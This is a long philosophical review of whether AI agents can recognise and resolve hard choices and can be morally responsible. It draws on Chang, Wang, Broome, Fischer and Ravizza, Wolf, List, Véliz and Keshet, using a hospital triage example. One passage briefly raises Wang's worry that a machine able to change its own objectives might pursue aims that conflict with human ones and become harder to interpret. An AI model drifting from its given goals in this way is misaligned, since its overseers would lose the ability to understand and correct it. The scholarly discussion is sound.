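In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, presented at a 2026 conference on fairness and accountability in computing, Wang (2025) asks whether a machine could do what the committee does. He calls the options in a hard choice incommensurable, meaning only that neither is better and they are not equal. This definition includes parity but does not assume Chang's theory of it. He separates the *identification problem*, whether a machine can tell that a choice is hard, from the *resolution problem*, whether it can then form a preference by deliberating.

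A weighted sum cannot identify a hard choice because one total is always higher or the two are equal. Engineers can instead compare options without adding up their scores, by finding the *Pareto front*, the set of options for which any alternative that is better in one respect is worse in another. Plans A and B are both on the front, since A is better for survival and B for fairness. Both stay there after the new drug improves plan A, so this method does not force the program to prefer A.

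However, an option can be on the front without being hard to choose or reject. A plan C that scored 0.81 for survival and 0 for fairness would join plans A and B on the front because it would have the highest survival score. Few people would hesitate to choose plan A over it, since plan A scores only 0.01 lower for survival and 0.40 higher for fairness. Plans that are exactly equal in overall value can also be on the front together, so the front does not distinguish hard choices from easy ones or from ties.

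Wang gives a real example from medicine, in which Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for distributing donated livers in the United States. They compared the policies on total deaths, regional differences in access, transport distance and the severity of the recipients' illness. They showed which policies were on the Pareto front and left the choice among them to policymakers. One candidate policy ranked patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance from the donor hospital. Once adopted, a rule like that ranks patients for every liver, but the rankings don't show whether the policymakers found it hard to choose the rule.

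Wang suggests that engineers might solve the identification problem with an *ensemble*, a group of scoring rules inside one machine, each using a different permissible set of weights. If every rule picked the same option, the machine would prefer it, and if the rules disagreed, it would count the choice as hard. He takes the idea from Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either.

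Suppose the hospital's staff think weights of 0.7/0.3 and 0.5/0.5 are both permissible, and build an ensemble from those two rules. The table also shows the original program at 0.6/0.4.

| Weights (survival / fairness) | Plan A | Improved plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.680 | 0.687 | 0.630 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.640 | 0.646 | 0.640 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.605 | 0.650 |

The first rule picks plan A and the second picks plan B. They still pick different plans after the improvement, so the ensemble passes the small-improvement test. If survival under plan A rose above 0.90, both rules would pick plan A and the choice would no longer be hard.

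Wang offers the ensemble as a concept and has not tested it. The staff would still have to decide which weights are permissible, and the ensemble draws an exact line at 0.90 where the committee would probably see none. The ensemble would also produce the same disagreements if the staff believed that one set of weights was correct but didn't know which. Wang notes that a related technique, robust optimisation, makes that assumption, and he insists that not knowing the right weights is different from there being no uniquely right weights. But the difference lies in what the staff take the weights to mean. The machine could alert the committee to the right cases without understanding why they were hard.

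### Language models

Wang accepts the objection that a chatbot can call a choice hard and explain why. He also accepts that his argument about optimisers may not apply directly to language models, which produce text by predicting what comes next. But he doubts that such a model makes a choice when someone asks it to decide between Lisbon and Barcelona. It has no holiday to spend or money to save, and he thinks it is playing the role of someone who has both.

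Some researchers nevertheless treat language models as decision-makers, and Wang argues that their studies have not shown that the models can identify hard choices. Several studies assume from the start that a model prefers one option or is indifferent. Others examine dilemmas in which principles conflict, but principles can conflict in easy choices too. A model that gives each answer half the time has not necessarily identified a hard choice either, because a tie or a lack of information could have the same result. In theory, developers could train a model to predict which choices people find hard, but Wang thinks this is impractical because records of what people chose rarely show whether they had a preference, were indifferent or found the options incommensurable.

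His argument about language models is weaker than his case against weighted sums. He shows that a weighted sum leaves no room for a hard choice, but his argument about language models shows mainly that nobody has demonstrated that they can identify one. Predicting text may also be compatible with weighing considerations. His claim that all current AI agents fail to identify hard choices therefore goes beyond what he establishes.

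He does not claim that the failure is always a defect. People have long relied on ordinary programs that do not register any choice as hard, and a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its passenger would be useless and dangerous. But he thinks we would distrust Sartre's student if the student had found it easy to choose between his mother and the Free French, and that we may reasonably feel some of the same distrust towards a machine that makes grave choices for us.

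### Resolving a hard choice

If the hospital removed one of the two rules from its ensemble, the remaining rule would pick a plan, but Wang would not call this resolving the choice. To resolve it, the agent has to start without a preference and reach one by deliberating, changing its objectives along the way. People can do this by reconsidering their ends and priorities. Wang says no known technology lets an AI agent change its objectives in a similar way. Some systems modify their own reward to a limited extent, but they do so under higher-level procedures that people designed for their own purposes. He acknowledges that he is relying on expert opinion here and has no proof.

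He then argues that if some AI agents should be accountable for some of their choices, which he calls a big "if", they can be accountable for hard choices only if they can and do resolve them. He reasons that random selection breaks the causal connection between an agent's internal states and what it chooses, and so partly releases the agent from accountability.

The condition seems too strong. If the committee tossed a coin for the bed, the coin would explain why plan A won, but the members would still be accountable for using a coin and for deciding that both plans were acceptable. A committee that drifts hasn't resolved its choice either, yet its members' tiredness and wish to please the chair cause the result. Wang's argument supports a narrower claim, that an agent that picks at random cannot defend plan A over plan B as expressing its own priorities, because those priorities did not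 favour plan A.

Even if engineers could build machines that resolve hard choices, Wang is unsure that they should. A machine that can change its objectives might pursue aims that conflict with ours. It would need only some freedom to set its own goals, but he thinks it may be difficult to allow just enough. People may also want to make some value trade-offs themselves, even if machines could make them, and changing objectives would make a machine's decisions harder to interpret. Still, such machines may be useful when no person is available to decide and random selection is inappropriate.

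### Whether a machine could commit

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, had already drawn a firmer conclusion from Chang's theory. He argues that hard choices disprove the computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, which holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. He also argues that a machine cannot reliably learn someone's values by watching what she chooses, as Russell's preference-satisfying machine would try to do. If Alice takes pie over sorbet, she may think the pie is better or that the two are on a par.

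Goodman's main example is an algorithm that recommends job candidates and has to be fair to men and women. Its designers must first define fairness mathematically, and researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that three conditions behind many of these definitions cannot generally all hold at once. One requires the algorithm's probability estimates to be equally well calibrated for both sexes, and the other two require a balance in average scores. Goodman concludes that some conceptions of fairness are on a par and that only people can commit to one, which they can then build into a machine. He calls delegating such a choice to AI both impossible and unconscionable.

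The proof shows that designers have to give something up, but not that the definitions are on a par, since one might be better for hiring and another for granting bail. Goodman would need to show that a small improvement in one definition leaves the choice as hard as before, and he does not try. He also cites psychological evidence that people often construct their preferences as they choose. But the best-known findings are that people rank things differently depending on whether they are asked to choose or to name a price, which looks more like inconsistency than commitment.

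Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* (2022), offer a different reason why robots cannot commit. They compare commitments to promises, contracts and the decisions of a meeting, which create reasons because the people who make them have a suitable authority. They call the ability to create reasons in this way a *normative power*. A robot can end up doing one thing rather than another, but they hold that it has no will to exercise and no personal autonomy that others ought to respect.

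Laitinen and Sahlgren also doubt that designers can commit on a robot's behalf. Suppose the hospital's engineers instruct the program to favour survival whenever two plans are on a par. The program will then treat plan A as better, so it won't recognise a hard choice. Next month it may face a slightly fairer version of plan B, and it is unclear whether the engineers' commitment would still settle the matter. They add that programming a robot exercises power, but not necessarily normative power. Someone who rigs a voting machine determines the result without having the authority to vote for everyone else. A user could make each hard choice remotely, perhaps when a delivery robot stops and phones her, but the robot would then be much less autonomous.

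These are good reasons to deny that designers can settle every hard choice in advance. The argument that robots themselves cannot settle them is weaker. A promise needs someone to accept it, so it matters whether others recognise the robot's authority. Chang's commitments don't need that recognition, so if a robot cannot make them, it must lack something internally, and Laitinen and Sahlgren say little about what that is. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports a 2025 lecture in which Chang said that machines can predict how a person would commit but can never replicate the commitment. The distinction is sound, because even a perfect prediction of someone's wedding vow does not marry her to anyone. But it shows only that a machine cannot make her commitments, and leaves open whether it could make its own.

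### Vagueness and ignorance

John Broome thinks hard choices come from vagueness. His chapter *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* (in Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability*, 2022) begins with colours. Pure red is definitely redder than a reddish orange, and bluish purple definitely isn't. For some colours between red and purple, it is vague whether they are redder than the orange, and making one of them slightly redder may not settle the matter. "Better" may work the same way. If it is vague whether plan A is better than plan B, an extra 0.01 of survival may not remove the vagueness. Vagueness could therefore explain the result of the small-improvement test, which Chang attributes to parity.

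Broome once based his case on what he called the *collapsing principle*. It says that if plan A is definitely not better than plan B, but it is not definite that plan B is not better than plan A, then plan B is definitely better. Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, called the principle dubious, and Broome now accepts a counterexample from Luke Elson. When planning a holiday, Elson prefers any large country to any country that isn't large, and otherwise doesn't care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is borderline. If we compare France with Ireland, the principle implies that France is definitely large, but if we compare France with China, it implies that France is definitely not large.

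Broome now relies partly on a puzzle about successive choices. On Monday the committee can choose plan A or an improved plan B, and it chooses plan A. Before anyone moves a patient, the improvement becomes unavailable. On Tuesday the committee chooses the original plan B over plan A. Neither choice seems wrong, yet the committee has ended up with a worse plan than the improved plan B it could have had. Broome argues that vagueness best explains what went wrong, because it allows an option to be better to a greater or lesser degree even within the borderline zone.

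Elson does not reject Broome's conclusion, despite his counterexample. Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* argues that vagueness can explain most of the puzzling features of these choices without the collapsing principle. He also criticises another of Chang's arguments, which begins with Michelangelo being clearly more creative than a terrible composer. If we improve the composer in tiny steps until he is as good as Mozart, it seems that no single step could make him impossible to compare with Michelangelo. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, replies that this is probably the same old fallacy as arguing that a heap of sand will always remain a heap because removing one grain never stops it being one. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, resists Broome in a different way, with a formal model in which value comparisons can be vague and some options are also incommensurable.

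Chang replies to Broome that vagueness would make hard choices too easy. If it were merely vague which plan was better, the committee could settle the matter arbitrarily by making "better" more precise in whichever way it liked. This argument will persuade only those who already think it is wrong to settle such choices arbitrarily. Wang agrees with Chang that people can resolve hard choices, but he sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin between Lisbon and Barcelona.

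If Broome is right, the committee still differs from a program with fixed weights, because the program's totals are never vague. But commitment loses its special role in hard choices. Wang's ensemble would also fit Broome's theory at least as well as it fits Chang's. Broome treats a vague statement as definitely true when it is true under every acceptable way of making it precise, and the ensemble likewise prefers plan A when plan A wins under every permissible set of weights.

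Another possibility is that one plan is better and nobody can tell which. Wang calls this a minority view. Chang's diner is a good counterexample because the diner is the authority on what tastes better to her, but the committee has no such authority over which patient should get a bed. For cases like the committee's, Chang argues that people can be practically certain that neither option is better and that the two are not equal, just as someone can be certain enough that she turned off the kitchen lights that she doesn't go home to check. She adds that we need more confidence when more is at stake. Her reply is therefore least secure in high-stakes choices, which are the ones for which we most want to hold someone responsible.

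### Whether commitment is arbitrary

Suppose parity is real and the committee commits to survival. Why did it commit to survival rather than fairness? If its members had a reason, it seems they should have counted it when they compared the plans. Chang herself raises a similar objection to Raz, who thinks wanting a pear can make it rational to choose the pear over an incomparable banana. She replies that if the desire is relevant, it should have counted from the start. But if the members had no reason, their commitment looks much like picking.

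Chang would say that commitments create reasons and need not rest on prior ones. Commitments also affect later choices, whereas a coin toss need not. Taylor objects to Sartre that if we had created a claim by choosing, we could cancel it at will. Against Chang, this objection applies only to the reasons that commitment adds, because she agrees that the student's mother and country have claims on him whatever he chooses. Chang says that a person can undo a commitment in the next moment if she can no longer put herself behind it, so a commitment made in the morning could give her a decisive reason that she no longer has by noon.

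A further difficulty arises when the choice affects other people. Someone who commits to philosophy mostly risks her own income. If the dead patient's family ask why he didn't get the bed, and the members answer that they had committed themselves to survival, the family may reasonably say that the committee's identity was not his concern. The members have a real defence if they show that the given reasons did not favour plan B. Their commitment explains what they did next, but it adds little to the justification they owe the family.

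### Easy wrongs

Most acts we blame people for are not hard choices. In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), the interviewer raised a version of this objection, suggesting that machines which cannot recognise parity would go wrong only in hard cases. Chang replied by describing well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. The choices need not be bad, but a child who always follows them gives up some of her agency, and people who leave their hard choices to machines would do the same. Her reply gives a reason to worry about people who rely on machines, but it has no bearing on whether a machine is responsible for what it does.

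Suppose an administrator gives the bed to a donor's nephew who has a cold, and both of the other patients die. His choice was not hard, and on Chang's account no commitment could have made it right, because the given reasons had already settled it. We blame him because he could see those reasons and ignored them. Perhaps anyone who can recognise such reasons can also commit when they don't settle a choice, but even then the administrator is responsible here because he recognised the reasons.

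## Responsibility as the ability to respond to reasons

The administrator who gives the bed to the donor's nephew is at fault if he saw the reasons against it and could have acted on them. Perhaps responsibility never requires more than that. If so, an agent that can recognise the relevant reasons and act on them can be responsible whether it has one aim or many, and whether or not its values are part of its identity.

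This idea fits the way we excuse people. A three-year-old has plenty of desires and some fierce attachments, but we don't blame her much for hitting her brother because she barely grasps why she shouldn't. We also excuse a woman with advanced dementia who picks up someone else's handbag without understanding that it isn't hers, though she may still be devoted to her church, a value central to her identity. We do blame a man who parks in a disabled space to avoid the rain, because he saw the sign and knew what it was for, even though the act expresses nothing deep about him. Williams (2017), in *Responsibility, Rationality and Judgment*, finds the same thought in Wallace, who argues that it is fair to hold people responsible if they have a general power to grasp moral reasons and to control what they do accordingly.

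### Guidance control

Fischer and Ravizza have worked out this idea in the most detail. In *Precis of My Way*, Fischer (2010) explains the kind of control they mean with two car journeys. On the first, a driver turns right and could have turned left. On the second he also turns right, but the steering has a fault he doesn't know about, and the car would have gone right whatever he did. He steers in the same way on both journeys, so he has *guidance control* of the car on both. He has *regulative control*, the power to make the car go somewhere else, only on the first. Fischer thinks responsibility requires only guidance control. On the second journey the driver could still have tried to turn left, but Frankfurt's story of Black and Jones is meant to remove even that alternative.

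An agent has guidance control of an act if the act comes from a mechanism that is the agent's own and is *moderately reasons-responsive*. "Mechanism" means only the way the agent came to act, such as ordinary deliberation. To test for responsiveness, we hold the mechanism fixed and ask what the agent would have done if the reasons had been different.

Fischer and Ravizza (1998), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, set a stricter requirement for recognising reasons than for reacting to them. Recognition must be regular, meaning that the agent would see sufficient reason to act differently in a range of possible situations, that these situations form an understandable pattern, and that some of the reasons are moral. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, illustrate the need for this pattern with someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. If she would see that $5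 million was too much to pay but not that $6 million was, we would doubt that she was responsible for buying the ticket.

In Fischer and Ravizza's account, an agent's ability to react to reasons can be much weaker than its ability to recognise them. It is enough that, in one possible situation, the agent would see sufficient reason to act differently and would act differently because of it. The reason need not be a moral one. A doctor who knows she should check patients' files and never bothers is therefore responsible for not checking if a large enough bonus would have made her do it. Fischer and Ravizza defend this by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece", so that a mechanism that can react to one reason to act differently can react to any. Several critics reject that claim.

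The mechanism must also be the agent's own. A scientist might make someone respond to reasons perfectly well by secretly stimulating her brain, but Fischer denies that the person would be responsible. How a mechanism becomes someone's own over time is a separate question. None of these conditions refers to how many values an agent has, or to whether giving one up would change who the agent takes itself to be.

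### A refusal outside the score

Suppose the patient who gets the bed under plan A has a valid signed refusal of intensive care in his file. The scores measure only fairness and expected survival with treatment, so they don't change. The program compares 0.68 with 0.63 and picks plan A. The committee reads the refusal and gives the bed to the other patient.

The program is receptive to some considerations. If survival under plan A fell from 0.80 to 0.72, plan A's total would drop to 0.624 and the program would pick plan B. It would do the same at any lower figure, so its responses form a more orderly pattern than most shoppers' do. Fischer also requires an agent to recognise some reasons *as* moral, and it is hard to see how the program could, since it would treat the price of oil in the same way. But even if we count survival and fairness as moral reasons that it responds to, it cannot register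 the refusal in this case or any other.

Todd and Tognazzini show that Fischer and Ravizza's conditions, as first stated, do not deal with this kind of blindness. They imagine a man, Tony, who slaps you to amuse a friend. Tony can see that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, and he sometimes holds back because of it, but he inexplicably cannot see that your pain is a reason not to slap you. He seems to meet the conditions, yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not have recognised. If Fischer and Ravizza answer that Tony's pattern is too odd to count as understandable, they must also excuse him when he slaps Jessica, whose pain he does recognise as a reason. Todd and Tognazzini consider replying that anyone who can recognise one reason of a given type can recognise them all, but then Tony could be blind to the whole type.

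Their solution is to require a possible situation in which the same mechanism operates, the same reason is present, and the agent recognises it. The program does not meet this condition, so it is not responsible for overriding the refusal, however well it handles survival rates. The committee decides by reading files, so it would meet the condition even if its members had overlooked the paper, and they could still be to blame.

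Now suppose the hospital staff add a box for refusals, and the program subtracts 1 from any plan that gives intensive care to someone who has refused it. Plan A falls to −0.32 and the program picks plan B, as the committee did. If recognising a reason just means choosing differently when it is present, the program and the committee no longer differ, at least for refusals.

The committee is better than the program at dealing with reasons that nobody foresaw, but the difference is one of degree. The patient may have told a paramedic that he had changed his mind, or his son may have bullied him into signing. The committee's members could see why this mattered without having a rule about it, whereas the program would need another box, and someone would first have to notice that it was missing. But committees miss things too, and a language model that read the whole file might pick out the paramedic's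 note without being told to look for it.

The program and the committee differ more seriously in what their responses depend on. The program subtracts 1 because someone has ticked a box. If an engineer wired the box to a record of which patients are left-handed, the program would mark down plans that treat left-handed patients in the same way. The committee changed its choice because it understood that the patient had made a decision about his own body. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, uses an imagined "Moral Decision Machine" to argue that artificial agents can in principle respond to moral reasons, but that this machine and many others would not be responsible because they rely on other people's moral judgement. Relying on others can't be the whole problem, since a new nurse who honours refusals because the ward's protocol requires it is surely responsible for what she does.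 Unlike the program, which cannot notice anything wrong with its −1, she could notice that a colleague was using the protocol to get rid of difficult patients.

Fischer and Ravizza could accept this without adding a requirement about values, because if a rule is mistaken, that is itself a reason not to follow it. The program would be unable to recognise reasons of that kind even with a longer list of boxes.

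### The convinced utilitarian

A doctor becomes convinced as a student that only total well-being matters. She always chooses the option she expects to produce the most well-being, and when two options tie, she picks either. One night she finds a patient's written refusal of treatment, calculates that he will be glad to have lived, shreds it and gives him a bed. The patient would blame her when he woke up. It would be no defence that she was maximising a single quantity, and he might well regard that as the worst part.

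She is the hardest case for anyone who thinks a responsible agent must weigh many values against each other. She is less of a problem for Taylor or Watson, since she believes in her theory and may be proud of her clear-sightedness. But even if she held the theory as she might hold an opinion about interest rates, without feeling that it reflected who she is, it would still be her fault that the refusal ended up in the shredder.

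A defender of many values might reply that she adopted her theory and could drop it, whereas the program did not adopt its weights and cannot drop them. The point about adoption is weak, since we would still blame her if she had simply got the theory from her parents. The point about dropping the theory is better, but it can't require that she would actually change her mind, since some responsible people are so sure of their views that no argument would move them. It does seem necessary that she can understand an objection to her theory and see how it might count against it. When the patient says that the decision was his to make, she can understand his objection even if she rejects it.

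But that is an ability to recognise reasons. Anyone who makes this reply therefore supports Fischer and Ravizza and gives up the claim that responsible agents must have more than one value. It also follows that a single score is not in itself what prevents the program from being responsible.

The doctor has one standard for making decisions but many other motives. She is fond of her children, gets bored in meetings and may feel slightly sick as she feeds the paper into the shredder. Such feelings may be part of how she knows what a refusal means to the person who signs it. Her example therefore shows that someone can be responsible while deciding everything by one quantity, but not that a being with only one motive would understand enough to be responsible for anything.

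### The dictator's son

Some people may be unable to see the moral reasons against what they do. Wolf (1987), in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, imagines JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator. JoJo spends his boyhood with his father, grows to admire him, and as an adult has people imprisoned, tortured and killed on a whim. On reflection, he wants to be this sort of person and fully endorses the values his acts express, so he meets the conditions that Frankfurt and Watson set. Wolf still doubts that he is responsible, because after such a childhood he could hardly have come to see that his values were wrong. She concludes that a responsible agent must also be *sane*, in the special sense of being able to know right from wrong.

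In her later work this leads to an asymmetry between praise and blame, which Williams explains. A person too corrupt to see any reason to act well is not to blame, but a person so honest that she could not steal still deserves praise. Responsibility depends on the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons, which the honest person has even though she cannot do otherwise.

Wolf relies on readers agreeing with her about JoJo. Faraci and Shoemaker had found that their students agreed only after a lot of coaching, so they ran a survey, reported in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (2010). They gave each of three groups of 30 students a different story and asked how blameworthy JoJo was on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely).

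| Story | Average blame |
|---|---|
| A sadistic dictator, with nothing about his childhood | 5.80 |
| JoJo, raised by his father in a country cut off from the world | 4.77 |
| The same JoJo, after a year abroad where he sees leaders respect their people | 4.93 |

JoJo's upbringing reduced the blame by about a point, which was statistically significant, but everyone still thought he was at least partly to blame. Faraci and Shoemaker had expected the year abroad to make people blame him more, but it made almost no difference. They suggest that JoJo is ignorant of morality but capable of learning it, and that people think he should have known better even though his childhood made that difficult.

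The survey is a problem for Wolf's appeal to intuition, but it is less informative about whether incapacity is an excuse. None of the stories described JoJo as *unable* to see that torture is wrong, and the students may have assumed that he could. The samples were also small, as Faraci and Shoemaker acknowledge.

Williams has a different objection, that complete deafness to arguments against racism may be an especially deep vice and no excuse. On Wolf's view, the people we most need to hold responsible would often be the least responsible. It is also hard to tell who has the relevant ability. Many people behave decently while those around them expect it, then betray their neighbours when a tyrant takes over. Williams suggests that their ability to act well may exist partly because others are ready to blame them. If so, we can't first establish that someone has the ability and then use it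 to justify blaming her. Blame plays no such part in how the program works.

### Psychopaths

JoJo is imaginary, so philosophers often turn to psychopaths as a real case. According to Baxter (2017), psychopaths do not seem to be wrong about the facts that bear on their choices, but they seem to lack an important kind of understanding. They act deliberately and can explain their plans. But many of them apparently cannot see another person's suffering as a reason to stop.

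Watson holds that a psychopath's cruelty is attributable to him because it expresses his character, but that he is not accountable for it because he cannot take part in the relationships in which people make moral demands on each other. Dana Nelkin denies even that the cruelty is attributable to him. She argues that cruelty involves a kind of moral disregard, and that someone who cannot recognise moral considerations cannot disregard them in that way. Talbert replies to her in *Psychopaths and Symmetry* (2021). On the view he has defended, a psychopath may be incapable of any judgement with moral content, but he can still judge what counts as a reason for him. If he sees that you are in pain and judges that this gives him no reason to stop, he shows enough disregard for you to justify your resentment.

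Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, argues that even psychopaths who know what morality requires do not deserve full blame, because their acts lack the right kind of content. For example, a man might know that stealing is wrong only in the way a tourist knows which hand to eat with. He breaks a rule when he steals, but he may not be expressing the contempt for his victim that another thief would.

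Psychopaths also cast doubt on the claim that reactivity is all of a piece. Suppose a man fully recognises moral reasons but would hold back only if a policeman were in the room. Under Fischer and Ravizza's conditions he is responsible, because he can react to one sort of reason and they infer that he can react to every other. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) argues that psychopathy counts against this inference, since it suggests that reactivity involves at least two separate systems. If that is right, a man might be able to react to a threat but not to a plea. For Baxter, responsibility depends on the type of reason, so psychopaths are not responsible for failing to act on the kinds of reasons they cannot respond to. This fits well with what Todd and Tognazzini say about Tony.

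Watson's view seems the most plausible. We can readily call a psychopath cruel, but we know that an apology from him would be worthless. Talbert is right that victims feel resentment, though a victim's resentment might fade if she came to believe that the psychopath had never been able to see why hurting her was wrong.

The program would not be to blame even on Talbert's view. Suppose the staff add the box for refusals but give it a weight of zero. The program then has the refusal in its data but ignores it when choosing. It is rather like a psychopath who hears your objection and carries on, except that he has judged that the objection doesn't matter. The zero may mean that the administrator thought refusals unimportant or that she forgot to finish the form, and nothing in the program distinguishes the two. The dispute between Talbert and Wallace would matter more for a machine that could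 judge every kind of reason except moral ones. Talbert's argument would allow us to blame it, whereas Wallace, who exempts psychopaths, would have to exempt it too.

### Free will without a mystery

Fischer and Ravizza don't need to decide whether a machine could have done otherwise. Christian List thinks free will requires the ability to do otherwise, and that a machine could have this ability. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) sets three conditions for free will. The first is *intentional agency*, which means acting towards goals based on states such as beliefs and desires. The second is *alternative possibilities*, which means having more than one course of action open. The third is *causal control*, which means that those states make the difference to what the agent does. When List raises his arm to vote yes, his intention makes the difference because he would not have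 raised his arm without it, and with it he would also have raised his arm in similar circumstances. The exact state of his neurons is too specific to make the difference, since many other neural states would have led to the same vote.

Unlike Frankfurt and Fischer, List thinks the second condition is necessary. Martin Luther supposedly said "I can do no other" when the Church asked him to renounce his criticisms. List thinks Luther did have a choice, but could not have chosen differently without abandoning his values, which he was unwilling to do. The same could be said of the utilitarian doctor, however certain she is.

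List argues that a computer running a deterministic program can still have alternatives, because we can describe the same system at different levels. The complete state of its circuits fixes what happens next. A description of its beliefs, goals and options leaves out most of that detail, so many different circuit states fit it, and some may lead to different actions. More than one action can therefore be possible at this higher level, which List considers the relevant one because it is where we find agents and choices at all. The same is true of people if their brains are deterministic. An agent's choices can also be predictable. List's friends know that he dislikes alcohol and always orders something else, but he still chooses his drink.

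A critic could say that leaving out detail makes almost anything look open, including where a roulette ball will land. List can answer that the ball has no goals and so fails the first condition. It is harder to say whether this kind of openness is enough for a real ability to do otherwise. Anyone who doubts that it is can still accept Fischer and Ravizza's account, which does not require that ability.

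List tests whether a system meets the three conditions with a method borrowed from Daniel Dennett, which asks whether we explain the system's behaviour better by treating it as an agent that makes choices. List treats a good explanation of this sort as evidence of agency, whereas Dennett sometimes treats it as what agency consists in. A chess computer fails the test because we can describe its behaviour equally well with a mechanical rule that takes each position on the board to the next. We could also say that it considers its legal moves and chooses the one with the highest score, but List sees no need to add a choice. The hospital's program is simpler still, since two multiplications and an addition for each plan, followed by a comparison, explain everything it does.

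List excludes the chess computer because a simpler explanation of its behaviour is available. He does not object to maximising as such, and he would accept a machine as a choosing agent if it were so complex that we could in practice explain it only in terms of beliefs and goals. But complexity seems a doubtful guide. If the hospital's program had ten thousand weights instead of two, nobody could follow its calculations, yet it would be doing the same kind of thing. List could say that talk of its beliefs would not explain its behaviour any better than the arithmetic does, which is probably right for a long weighted sum. It is less clear what he should say about a system whose goals we can describe but whose workings nobody understands, since a better theory of its workings might one day make talk of goals unnecessary.

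List regards free will as necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient, because responsibility also requires *moral cognition*, the capacity to think in moral terms. He thinks that great apes probably have free will in his sense, but that non-human animals largely lack moral cognition. If the hospital replaced its program with a machine that had real goals and alternatives but didn't understand why a refusal matters, the machine would have free will in List's sense, but it would be no more to blame for overriding the patient's wishes than a chimpanzee would be.

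## Whether responsibility requires feeling and understanding

Suppose engineers replaced the hospital's program with a machine that read the refusal in the patient's file and gave the bed to someone else. If a nurse objected that the machine gave survival too much weight, it would work through her objection and sometimes change its priorities. It would describe some of those priorities as central to what it is, but it would feel nothing. Several writers think this machine would be no more responsible for its decisions than the old program was. If they are right, philosophers who contrast optimisers with agents that can change their values have not identified what makes an agent responsible.

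### Moral zombies

Philosophers of mind use "zombie" to mean an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but has no conscious experience. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) asks whether such a being could be a moral agent. It could give to charity or betray its friends, but it would never feel guilt, pity or pleasure. Véliz thinks algorithms are partial examples, since they help decide who gets a job or goes to jail although we have no good evidence that they feel anything.

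Véliz argues that an agent can be responsible for hurting someone only if it understands what hurting someone means, and that only a being that has felt pain can understand this. It need not have felt every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour. She also argues that to value something is to care about it, so a being without feelings does not value anything. An algorithm's "values" are at most items on a list, perhaps each with a number for its importance. The program's weights of 0.7 for survival and 0.3 for fairness fit this description.

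Véliz argues that a being without values cannot act for moral reasons. Following Hume, she holds that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally. If you tell a zombie that it is standing on your foot, it will step off, but it is doubtful that your pain is its reason. She concludes that algorithms are not autonomous, because they do not govern themselves by reasons they care about, and not accountable, because they cannot recognise other people's claims on them.

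Véliz also concludes that moral agents need not identify with their desires. A calm person who loses her temper and screams at her partner may not recognise herself in what she did, but she is still a moral agent. So Véliz would not accept that responsibility depends on identity-linked values.

She does use one argument that depends on fixed aims. Some algorithms find customers for expensive, low-quality American colleges by looking for people in the poorest postal codes who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. These algorithms cannot ask whether it is right to prey on such people, and they cannot quit. This objection might not apply to the revising machine, but the argument from feeling still would.

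That argument is most convincing about cruelty. It is less clear that someone needs experience of pain to see what is wrong with overriding a patient's refusal of treatment, since the patient might be unconscious throughout and wake up glad to be alive. Overriding it is wrong because the decision was his. Véliz could answer that a being that had never cared about anything would not see why anybody's decisions mattered. That is plausible, but the requirement would then be caring, and she would still have to show that caring is impossible without pleasure and pain.

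Véliz's evidence for this comes from human beings. We flinch when we imagine injuring someone, partly because we remember being hurt. She also cites research in which psychopaths who tolerated more pain tended to be more callous. These findings suggest that human moral understanding depends on feeling, but they are weaker evidence about a machine, which might come to understand the same things in another way.

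A critic might say that anything that behaves as a moral agent is one. Véliz replies that algorithms only follow proxies for moral reasons. If engineers told a machine never to make people cry, it would refuse to vaccinate children. They could add an exception for vaccinations, but the machine would go wrong again in the next case they had not foreseen. This reply is good against the old program but has less force against a machine that handles unforeseen cases as well as the committee does.

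### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, reaches a similar conclusion about language models without relying on pain or pleasure. The argument has four premises:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments.
2. Such an agent must have intrinsic intentionality and must be able to attribute its actions to itself.
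3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models lack both intrinsic intentionality and the ability to attribute actions to themselves.

It follows that language models are not morally responsible.

Keshet supports the first premise by comparing someone who deliberately deceives a friend with someone who injures a friend during an epileptic seizure. Only the deceiver has committed herself to what she does.

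*Intentionality*, in the second premise, is the property of being about something. It is intrinsic when a thought means something to the one who has it, and derived when the meaning depends on other people's interpretation. If you think there is a dog in the yard and there isn't, you are mistaken. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a freezing room is malfunctioning rather than mistaken, because its reading has meaning only for the people who interpret it. Someone attributes an action to herself when she regards it as her own, for example when she admits that she broke a promise.

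According to the third premise, free will is a matter of authorship and acting for reasons, so an action can be free even if it was predictable. Keshet uses this to reject the argument that language models should be treated as choosers because they can give different answers to the same question.

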